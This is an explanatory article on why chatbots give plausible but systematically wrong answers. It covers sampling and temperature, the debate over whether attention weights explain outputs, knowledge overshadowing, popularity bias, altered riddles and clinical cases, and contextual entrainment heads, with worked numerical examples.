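# Why chatbots give plausible but systematically wrong answers: bias, salience and detection

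## How a chatbot forms an answer, and what makes an error systematic

A user who wants to wash a car asks a chatbot, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when this question spread on social media in February 2026, all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking.

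Chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. These models are prone to hallucination, meaning they produce plausible statements that are false or unsupported. Some hallucinations are random slips that change from one attempt to the next. Others are systematic errors, wrong answers that recur in the same direction under the same conditions. The "walk" reply is a systematic error. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-meter version of the question twenty times with no further instructions, and none of the replies was correct.

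### From prompt to reply

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process for the next position.

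Most chatbots also have a setting called temperature, written T. The model divides all logits by T before it applies the softmax. Suppose a reply has begun with "You should" and only three candidates for the next word matter. With invented logits of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities are as follows.

| Next word | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 3 | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
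| drive | 1 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| call | 0 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% |

A low temperature makes the leading word nearly certain and a high one gives the others more of a chance, but the order never changes, so "drive" is never the most likely word. The logarithm of the ratio of two candidates' probabilities equals the difference of their logits divided by T. In the table at T = 1, this is 2, or odds of about 7 to 1 for walking. Li and colleagues computed the same quantity for seven models with public parameters. In six of them, it averaged between 2.2 and 13.8 in favor of walking, or odds from about 9 to 1 up to nearly a million to 1.

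A model computes each token from the text before it, including the tokens it has already written. An early "walk" therefore makes reasons for walking more probable in the sentences that follow. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a reply from Google's Gemini that follows this pattern. It begins with the claim that walking is faster and more convenient, then lists reasons why driving so short a distance is inefficient. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but they produce that reasoning token by token too, so the same kind of error can occur there.

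The prompt affects the logits through attention, the operation by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Inside the model each token is a vector, a list of numbers. Learned matrices turn each vector into three others: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at the current position with the key of each earlier token, converts the results into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. In symbols:

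softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, with one token per row. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps these products from growing merely because the vectors have more entries. The softmax turns each row into weights that add up to one, and multiplying by V gives a weighted sum of the values for each token. In a chatbot's model, this sum includes only the values of that token and the ones before it.

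A model computes attention weights many times over. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes its own weights. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers of 32 heads, or 512 sets of weights for a single position. Between the attention steps, further layers transform each token's vector separately. Any single figure for a model's attention to a word is therefore either an average across heads and layers or a selection from them.

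Training sets the matrices, usually in three stages, and each can contribute to an error:

- In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The model picks up associations this way, and a common one, such as short distances with walking, can yield a high logit in a case where it does not apply.
- In instruction tuning, they continue with sample requests paired with good replies. Since most sample replies answer the request as it stands, the model may acquire a habit of answering where it ought to question a missing condition.
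- In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a human or automatic scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. If the scorer prefers agreeable or confident replies, the model shifts toward agreement or confidence whether or not the content is right.

The reply alone rarely reveals which stage is to blame.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a model is asked ten times at T = 1, each time in a fresh conversation, in which year a certain village church burned down. If its training text contained almost nothing about the fire, the ten replies might name nine different years, all wrong. The probabilities are spread thinly over many candidates, and sampling picks among them more or less by chance. Now suppose the model is asked the car wash question ten times and replies "walk" each time. Its probability sits almost entirely on one wrong answer,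 and further samples only repeat it. Researchers call a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning in every sample a self-consistent error.

When a chatbot answers the same question ten times and its errors are scattered, the most frequent answer may well be right, provided the correct answer is at least slightly more likely than any single wrong one. A majority vote cannot correct an error that the chatbot repeats in all ten answers.

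However, repetition is weaker evidence of a bias than it looks, because at a temperature near zero a model almost always gives its most probable candidate, even if that candidate is a guess only slightly more probable than the next. It is better evidence if the error persists through changes that shouldn't matter, such as a higher temperature or a different wording, or if it also appears in related questions, such as whether to walk to a nearby gas station to fill the tank.

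A model can also make systematic errors while being well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its actual share of correct answers. The confidence may come from the token probabilities, or the model may state it in words. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about 90 are correct. Calibration describes these answers as a group, so the ten or so wrong ones may be scattered among them or may all concern errands in which the user must bring something along. In the second case, calibration looks perfect overall, but the model's confidence on such errands is far too high. The token probability of 84.4% in the table is the probability that "walk" comes next in the text, and nothing in its computation checks whether walking gets the car washed.

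### Three meanings of salience

Many researchers explain a model's answer of "walk" by calling the phrase "50 meters" salient. "Salient" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a detail can be salient in one sense but not the others.

In the most ordinary sense, a salient detail is one that stands out to a person. The distance is the only number in the question, and a reader notices it at once. Wu and colleagues use the word this way when they define salience bias, in which a prominent detail decides the answer while the model overlooks a more important condition. A token may also be salient because it has a high attention weight, a number inside the model that a reader of the prompt can't see. Finally, a token may be salient because removing it changes the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define influence this way, as the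 log-probability of the model's reply given the full prompt minus its log-probability given the prompt with some tokens deleted. If deleting the distance cut the probability of "walk" from 84% to 42%, the influence would be the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

The distance in the car wash question is both prominent and influential, since Li and colleagues found that masking it moved all seven of their models toward "drive". At the start of a text, however, a token can receive a large attention weight without being at all prominent. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token frequently receives the highest weight in 98% of attention heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. Researchers call this token an attention sink, and it is often just a marker for the beginning of the text. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024),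 its key is unusually short but points in much the same direction as the queries, which is enough to produce a large weight.

From here on, "salience" on its own means how strongly a detail in the prompt influences the answer, whether or not the detail is relevant, because this is the sense that matters for wrong answers.

### Why a high attention weight does not prove influence

Attention weights are appealing as evidence because the model already computes them for every answer, whereas removal tests require a new run of the model for each deletion. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether the weights show which parts of the input influenced the answer.

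Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence, with a layer of attention on top. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word's input, and how much the prediction changes when the word is left out. On movie reviews, the average agreement was about 0.37 for sensitivity and 0.30 for leaving words out, where 1 means the same ranking of words and 0 means no relation. On a set of newsgroup posts, it was between 0.05 and 0.14. Next, they replaced the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", and replacing them with weights that highlighted "was" left the predicted score at 0.01. For many texts, they found very different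 weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. But when a few words almost determined the prediction, as in hospital notes of diabetic patients, changing the weights did change the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the swapped weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so weights inserted by hand for each text do not belong to any model that could have been trained. They also held that attention offers *an* explanation, and that a second explanation does not make it false. For a fairer test, they trained complete second models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, though these weights could not differ as much from the originals as the hand-inserted ones had. They then passed each set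 of weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On movie reviews, this network reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights trained to be different. The original weights had evidently captured some information about which words matter.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes what produced the output. They concede that their own results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation. Someone who claims that "50 meters" caused the answer "walk" needs a faithful explanation.

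Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, note that both positions rest mainly on experiments. The attention formula also shows that a token's effect depends on its value vector as well as its weight, because the output is a sum of weights times values. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write a token's contribution to a layer's output as the product of three factors: the attention weight, the length of the token's value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two. A token with weight 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while one with weight 0.4 and a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.4. Such a mismatch is realistic for the first token. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the first token's value vector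 is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the five models it covers. The cosine can also be negative, in which case the token's value vector points against the layer's output and cancels part of what the other tokens add.

Cunningham and Cirone checked this on four language models of seven to eight billion parameters. They ranked tokens by several measures, deleted those ranked as important or unimportant inside the model, and recorded how much its predictions worsened. Raw attention weights gave the worst ranking and the three-factor product the best. The first token contributes little as measured by that product, but the model predicted text less well when they shrank the token's value vector to zero. They infer that the token cancels out noise from many small weights elsewhere.

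Two other recent papers compare attention with behavior more directly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that forbid a model from using a word it was very likely to use. The share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it obeyed, so the weights could not be used to tell failures from successes. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%. This had no effect in two small models, showed signs of harm in a third and gave mixed results in a fourth. The evidence is thin because they ran few repetitions on the LLaMA models and confirmed the increase in attention only at short distances. They also tested only function words, and a number such as "50" might behave differently.

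Attention weights can still be useful. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model has to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One attention head puts high weight on the three distances that the answer mentions, while two others favor seemingly unrelated passages. Averaging over all heads mixes the useful ones with the rest, and the researchers describe such averages as unreliable. Their own method learns how much to rely on each head from examples in which they deleted tokens and measured the effect on the answer. It then predicts the effect of deletions about as well as methods that carry out many deletions for every new answer.

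## Common associations that displace the correct answer

A detail in the prompt can trigger a frequent association from the model's training that outweighs a rarer one that fits the question better. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered with Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. They call it knowledge overshadowing when a more frequent fact displaces a rarer one that shares part of its wording.

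### How two facts compete

Zhang and colleagues describe the competition with two groups of training statements that share a stretch of text, X_share. Statements in the frequent group add a distinguishing phrase x_a and lead to the output Y_a, while those in the rarer group add x_b and lead to Y_b. Overshadowing occurs when the prompt contains X_share and x_b, so that Y_b is correct, but the model produces Y_a. In another of their examples, Alibaba's Qwen model names Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. Here x_b is the word "African", and the model answers much as it would without that word.

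All the statements in both groups may be true. X_share leads to Y_a so often in the training data that the shared text alone gives Y_a a high logit, and the model has not learned from the few statements with x_b to rank the correct answer above Y_a. Even a fairly common fact can be displaced by a more common one.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in OLMo, a language model whose training text is public. They asked it who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, and it replied that the user was referring to Albert Einstein. They counted 11,365 affirmative and 7,265 negated mentions in the training text, a ratio of only about 1.6 to 1. This is a single example, and such counts depend on which phrasings the researchers include. For a more exact test, they needed to control the training data.

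### The law of knowledge overshadowing

Zhang and colleagues measure overshadowing with two probabilities. The recall rate, RR, is the probability of Y_a when the prompt contains x_a, where Y_a is right. The hallucination rate, HR, is the probability of Y_a when the prompt contains x_b, where Y_a is wrong. The relative hallucination rate is their ratio:

R = HR / RR

They found that R grows with the logarithm of three quantities:

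R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

P is the relative popularity of the two facts, m/n, where m is the number of training statements in the frequent group and n the number in the rarer one. L is the relative length, the number of tokens in X_share and x_b together divided by the number in x_b. If each word counts as one token, the shared text in "A famous singer in North Korea is" has six tokens and "singer" is one, so L is 7. S is the model's size in parameters. The constants α, β and γ set how steeply R rises, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the values at which each fitted line reaches zero.

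As an invented example, suppose α is 0.4, P_c is 1 and logarithms are to base 10. If the frequent fact appears 10 times as often as the rarer one, R is 0.4. If the model recalls the frequent fact 95% of the time, it wrongly gives that fact in 0.4 × 95%, or 38%, of the prompts about the rarer one. At a ratio of 100 to 1, R is 0.8 and the share is 76%. Each doubling of the ratio adds about 0.12 to R. Adding a few examples of the rarer fact therefore lowers R more when there are few to begin with, because going from one example to two lowers it as much as going from 50 to 100.

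To fit the law, the researchers trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of random tokens, which gave them exact counts and kept other knowledge from interfering. They varied P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100 and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, changing one quantity at a time. They then fine-tuned ordinary pretrained models on invented facts about topics such as times, places and genders. The lines fitted to the artificial data predicted these models' hallucination rates with an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to four percentage points when the actual rate is 50%.

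This is good agreement for such different data, but the law can hold only within a limited range, because HR is a probability and cannot exceed 1, whereas a logarithm grows without limit. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot measure P precisely for real-world knowledge, because people express the same fact in too many ways. For commercial models, whose training data is secret, they could vary only the length of the prompt. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box and asked for the chance that the cat would be alive when the box was opened. GPT-4o correctly answered 0%. When they mentioned the dead cat within a longer description of the box and its contents, it answered 50%, as in the well-known thought experiment with a living cat.

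They theorize that a model generalizes a frequent pattern better and so extends it to prompts where it does not belong. They derive an upper limit on the model's prediction error for the frequent fact and show that this limit falls as m and L increase. The derivation has little direct bearing on the rarer fact, so the main support for the law is experimental.

### Why a larger model can overshadow more and still be more accurate

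R is a ratio and concerns only pairs of competing facts, so the formula for S need not conflict with the experience that larger models answer more questions correctly. The following invented figures describe two models that each answer 90 questions about frequent facts and 10 about rarer ones.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate, RR | 40% | 90% |
| Hallucination rate, HR | 12% | 45% |
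| Relative rate, R | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Correct answers on frequent facts | 36 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Correct answers on rarer facts, at most | 8.8 of 10 | 5.5 of 10 |

Overshadowing is worse in the larger model, even though that model answers at least 81 of the 100 questions correctly and the smaller one at most 45. The smaller model has often not learned the frequent fact at all, so it has fewer chances to give that fact when a different answer is correct.

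Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and lose fine distinctions between facts in the process. Their evidence for an effect of size is narrower than their evidence for an effect of popularity. They gave every model the same data, but developers usually train larger models on more text, which contains more examples of rare facts. The models also came from several families with different designs, so size was not the only difference between them, and the largest had 13 billion parameters.

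### Amplifying the overshadowed words

The same paper proposes a remedy called CoDA, which changes how the model selects tokens and requires no retraining. The program first masks one word of the prompt at a time and compares the next-token probabilities with and without it. If masking "African" barely changes them, the word is probably overshadowed. The program then scores each candidate token y by

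log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

where X is the full prompt and X′ is the prompt with the overshadowed word masked. Suppose "Bengio" has a probability of 50% with the full prompt and 60% with "African" masked, while the name of an African researcher has 10% and 1%. With natural logarithms, the scores are −0.18 and 2.30, so the second name wins even though its probability was five times lower. To keep out nonsense, the program considers only tokens with at least 1% of the leading candidate's probability.

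In one test, a model had to finish a well-known proverb with an unusual last word given in the prompt. CoDA raised the share of correct answers from 28.8% to 41.9% for Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In another test, the researchers replaced the answer in a document with a different name, and the model had to give the replacement. The share of correct answers rose from 8.5% to 26.8%. The largest gain was on artificial statements, from 21.6% to 49.5% for a model from the French company Mistral.

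Sampling several answers and choosing the most consistent one did not improve accuracy, which fell from 28.8% to 27.6% on the proverbs and from 20.8% to 16.4% on the artificial statements. This would be expected if the samples repeat the same error.

CoDA still left most answers wrong in several of these tests, and it worked less well as P and L increased. Its effect on general knowledge and reasoning was mixed. Llama 2 lost 1.5 points on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and gained 2.2 points on a set of questions from web searches. The method also requires access to token probabilities and extra computation for every word it masks.

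### Popular answers and confident errors

If frequent facts displace rarer ones, wrong answers should be better known than the right ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Popular but Wrong* with questions about the directors of movies, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They could not see the models' training data, so they estimated how well known a person or place is from the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and a given answer.

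About 40 to 70% of the wrong answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, were more popular than the right answer, depending on the type of question. About 20 to 40% appeared with the subject of the question more often than the right answer did. For example, a model might name a movie's producer when asked for its director. Most wrong answers met at least one of these two conditions.

The lower end of the first range is weak evidence, however, because about half of the wrong answers would be more popular than the right ones even if the model drew both from the same pool without regard to popularity. The medians also differ by subject. When GPT-3.5 gave wrong birthplaces, the cities it named had a median of 186 language editions, against 75 for the correct ones. For songs, the medians were 39 and 31.5. For movies, they were 5 and 21, so the typical wrong director was less known than the right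 one. The bias toward famous answers is clear for birthplaces, where the model was least accurate, and slight or absent for songs and movies.

Ni and colleagues also measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. Across six models and three topics, it averaged 0.765 for wrong answers. GPT-3.5 was more confident in a wrong answer when that answer often appears together with the subject of the question. After they controlled for popularity, the correlation was 0.50 for movies and 0.66 for songs, but only 0.04 for birthplaces. The correlation was no weaker in larger models. For movies, it was 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23 in Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

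The researchers then trained a small network to estimate whether an answer was correct, using the model's confidence and the Wikipedia counts. Average confidence in wrong answers fell to 0.254. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the extra training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.356 to 0.052 without any counts, and to 0.050 with the co-occurrence counts. The counts were more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUROC (the chance that a detector ranks a random error above a random correct answer) from 0.840 to 0.877.

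These are correlations, as Ni and colleagues point out, so they do not establish that popularity causes the errors. Zhang and colleagues varied popularity directly, but mostly with artificial or invented facts. Together, the two papers make it likely that frequency contributes to real errors, but they do not show what share it explains.

### Tracing an error to words in the prompt

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a more general account in which any set of words in the prompt can trigger a wrong answer. They call such a set a subsequence. Its words must appear in the same order as in the prompt but need not be next to each other. The association between a subsequence s and an output phrase o is

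Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in the output, given s in the prompt) / P(o in the output) ]

In an invented example, "Elton John" appears in 0.1% of all replies but in 2% of replies to prompts that contain "Lion King", so Ψ is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The researchers found a link of this kind in OLMo. When they described a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El", the model completed the name as Elton John, who is English. Elvis Crespo would have fit. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made Elton John even more likely, presumably because he wrote songs for that movie.

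If we assume for simplicity that the subsequences in a prompt are independent, the log-probability of a phrase is its general log-probability plus the Ψ values of all those subsequences. The model makes an error when the sum for a wrong phrase exceeds the sum for the right one. If the wrong sum is much larger, the model makes the error confidently and repeatedly, but if the two are nearly equal, the error is random because sampling decides between them. Subsequences are not really independent, since words such as "New" and "York" tend to occur together, so the sum is more useful for illustrating how phrases compete than for calculating the outcome.

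The account also explains why rare associations stay weak. In a simplified model of training, Sun and colleagues show that the correction a subsequence receives is limited by its frequency multiplied by the language model's remaining error on it, so a rare subsequence receives little correction even when the prediction for it is far off.

Their tracing method searches for the words in a prompt that are responsible for a particular error. The program makes 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, such as "born" with "founded", and records which variants still produce the wrong phrase. It starts with single tokens, keeps the 20 most strongly associated with the wrong phrase, extends each by one more token from the prompt, and repeats. To test the result, the researchers kept half of the prompt's tokens, filled the gaps with random words or with text from other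 models, and checked whether the error returned. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it returned in 46.5% of cases when they kept the tokens their method selected, compared with 19.8% when they kept the tokens with the highest attention weights. Part of this advantage is built in, because the method selects tokens that reproduce the error across many prompts, which is also what the test measures.

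The researchers asked GPT-4o to summarize a scientific paper but gave it only the web link. GPT-4o instead described the well-known paper that introduced the training method Adam. The tracing method identified fragments of the link as triggers. When the researchers kept these fragments and replaced the rest of the prompt with gibberish, GPT-4o still named the Adam paper. For OLMo, they could also search the training text. The triggers that reproduced an error most reliably tended to be those that occurred most often in the same documents as the wrong phrase (correlation 0.72).

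### Errors on facts the model knows

Popularity does not account for every factual error. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied facts that Llama 2 gave correctly when asked in one wording but missed in another. They sorted about 200 of the failures by hand into wrong names, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant replies, and estimated each subject's popularity from its Wikipedia page views. They found no significant link between popularity and the type of error. When they compared the least and most popular subjects, wrong names made up 28 of about 50 failures in each group.

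This is consistent with overshadowing, because Jiang and colleagues measured the popularity of the subject, whereas overshadowing depends on how frequent the wrong answer is compared with the right one. They also found a weak tendency toward more errors on less popular subjects. But popularity cannot explain all of their results. Nearly half of the failures did not involve a wrong name, so a better-known name cannot have displaced the right one in those cases. And since the fact stayed the same while only the wording changed, the fact's overall frequency cannot explain why the model answered correctly one time and not the next.

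They then converted the model's internal state after each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. The right answer ranked first at some layer before the output in about 78% of the cases where the model answered correctly, but in only 31% of the cases where it failed. So when the model failed, it usually had not retrieved the fact under that wording, though in some cases the right answer gained probability in the middle layers and lost it later.

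### Familiar questions with a changed detail

Overshadowing is easiest to observe when someone changes a detail in a well-known question, because the answer the model has seen many times is then wrong. In a familiar riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that the question can be answered simply by counting the days. They wrote 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with ten attempts per question and without extended reasoning. They also gave each of 100 people a selection of the questions.

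| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models and the people scored about the same across both kinds of question, averaging 68% and 66%, but their errors went in different directions. On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from treating the question as a trick when a literal answer was enough.

The researchers also tested whether memorization was responsible by giving each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asking it to continue. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models that had memorized a riddle better were more likely to solve the original (an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 means no relation) and less likely to solve the altered version (0.76), as would be expected from overshadowing.

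All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drops. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest and answered 91% of all questions correctly, so a model can answer both the original riddles and the altered ones correctly.

Extended reasoning helps with such questions but does not solve the problem. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot day without a bridge and without wetting its fur. The heat rules out the obvious explanation that the river is frozen. The leading models scored almost perfectly on the original puzzles, but on the variants OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers, scored 29.5%.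 It missed 48 variants that o3 solved, and solved only 3 that o3 missed.

The models also produced needlessly elaborate solutions and made ordinary mistakes in logic, so not all of these errors come from recall. When the researchers gave five smaller models added instructions, such as not to make assumptions about missing information, accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. The best of the five reached 56.4%.

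The same habit can affect medical questions. *MedEinst* (2026) tests models on altered clinical cases in which a key piece of evidence separates the correct diagnosis from the one the case resembles. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for applying a familiar solution where it no longer fits. The paper distinguishes three kinds of failure in GPT-5 and two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. In the first, the model's reasoning never mentions the key evidence. In the second, it mentions the evidence but settles on the most likely diagnosis without trying to rule that diagnosis out. In the third, seen notably with GPT-5, the model invents a medical mechanism that makes the contrary evidence fit the wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 sorted the failures, and human experts checked only a subset, though they largely agreed with it. The third kind suggests why longer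 reasoning does not always help, because a model can use the extra steps to defend its first answer.

### Whether relying on frequency is rational

Fascendini and colleagues themselves raise the objection that these models behave sensibly, because if almost every question that looks like a riddle has had a trick answer, a trick answer is a good bet for the next one. Doctors reason similarly when they consider common illnesses before rare ones.

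The models scored 34.4 points higher than the people on the original riddles and 29.8 points lower on the altered versions. They would therefore do better than the people overall if more than about 46% of the riddles were originals. Outside an experiment, nearly all riddles are probably originals, so giving the familiar answer helps far more often than it hurts.

Guessing an answer from a question's familiar form is rational only until the model has evidence about its content. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that a cowboy riddle is the original version, and that the words "rode out on Monday" are 1,000 times as likely in an altered version. The odds become 99 to 1,000, and the chance that the trick answer is right drops to about 9%. Even if the user misremembered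 the riddle, the best reply would answer the question as written and mention the original.

The objection works best for facts that the model has not learned. If a model has no information about who directed an obscure movie, naming someone who directed many movies is a reasonable guess. But a well-calibrated model would give such guesses a low probability, so an average confidence of 0.765 in wrong answers is too high. The objection fails for the African researcher and the dead cat, where the prompt rules out the frequent answer. It also fails for the altered clinical cases. A doctor may start from the most common diagnosis, but base rates no longer justify it once a test result contradicts it, and they don't justify inventing a mechanism to explain the result away.

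Fascendini and colleagues reply that the distinction between pattern matching and rational inference from surface features doesn't matter, because the models don't evaluate the content in either case. That is a little too strong, since the models looked for a trick in 82.7% of the original riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones. The changed detail therefore affected many of their answers, though not enough of them.

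## How irrelevant words and position in the prompt sway the answer

A word in the prompt can change a chatbot's answer even if it has nothing to do with the question. Given the text "Greece is located on the continent of", Llama-3.1-8B gives "Europe" a high probability as the next word. If the sentence "Japan is in Asia" comes first, "Asia" becomes much more probable. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this effect contextual entrainment, in which a token becomes more probable merely because it has appeared in the prompt. Unlike knowledge overshadowing, which depends on how often a fact appeared in the training data, entrainment can occur with any word.

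### Contextual entrainment

Niu and colleagues built their prompts from a collection of simple facts and placed one of four kinds of context before each question.

| Context | Example before the question about Greece | Distracting token |
|---|---|---|
| Related | Japan is in Asia. | Asia |
| Irrelevant | Bananas are yellow. | yellow |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | Japan is in Africa. | Africa |

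Comparing the logits with and without the context showed that the distracting token became more probable in all five models tested, typically by a factor of 10 to 100. The models were GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The random word is the most telling case, because neither its meaning nor any fact connects "Promotion" with Greece. Meaning still affects the size of the increase, since false statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For example, "Japan is in Africa" raises the probability of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raises that of "Asia".

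A distracting token can become a hundred times more probable without changing the answer, because most such tokens start with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%. A hundredfold rise from 0.001% reaches only 0.1%. In questions about capitals, the distracting context lifted the wrong capital from an average rank of about 1,757 among all tokens to about 38, but the right capital still led by 7.69 logits, or odds of about 2,200 to 1. Entrainment is more likely to change the answer when the right answer has a small lead. When the researchers asked what color a fruit is on the inside, after a sentence about another fruit, the right color led by only 0.97 logits on average, or odds of 2.6 to 1, so the wrong color probably wins in many individual prompts.

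A distracting sentence can also help. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". After a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, its top candidates were "Spanish" and related words.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement to whole sentences. A sentence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so they compared the average per token with and without that sentence in the prompt. In six models, including the sentence raised this average by 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as probable on average. They also put true or false statements in the prompt, let the models answer freely, and counted correct answers. The true statements concerned another subject, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question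 about Tokyo, while the false ones contradicted the right answer, such as "Tokyo is part of France".

| Model | No context | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained only | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |
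| Average of six models | 74.1% | 55.9% | 46.5% |

The true statements test distraction more fairly than the false ones, because a model that repeats "Tokyo is part of France" may be relying on the prompt for facts. Instruction tuning removed most of the loss of accuracy from true statements in these two models. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, true statements lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 7.6% before instruction tuning and from 80.8% to 74.3% after it.

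Earlier text in the prompt also shifted the opinions that models expressed. Liu and Chu put a statement about one social issue before a question about another. Models that would otherwise have answered the question supportively still did so in 82.1% of cases after a supportive statement and in 73.4% after an opposing one.

### Entrainment heads

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, too many to try every combination, and testing heads one at a time misses those that work together. They used differentiable masking, which gives each head a switch. At 1 the switch leaves the head's output unchanged, and at 0 it sets the output to zero.

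Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, improves numbers in small steps, so it cannot directly adjust a switch that jumps between two values. The method therefore learns a score for each head, adds random noise to it and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. It rounds this number to set the switch but uses the unrounded number to work out how the score should change. The model's own parameters stay fixed, and the procedure tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

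logit of the distracting token − logit of the correct token + a penalty for the number of heads switched off

For questions about capitals, the method selected 36 attention heads, or 3.5% of the total. Across 15 types of fact, the share ranged from about 3 to 10%. One prompt stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the candidate answers, but fell to 53rd and 68th when the 36 heads were turned off. Turning off the heads reduced the model's performance on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by only 0.2 to 3%.

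Switching off these heads does more than undo the distraction. Without the distracting context, the correct capital led the wrong one by 10.76 logits. The context cut this lead to 7.69, and switching off the heads raised it to 13.20. The search rewards any change that favors the correct token over the distracting one, so it may also select heads that affect the answer in other ways.

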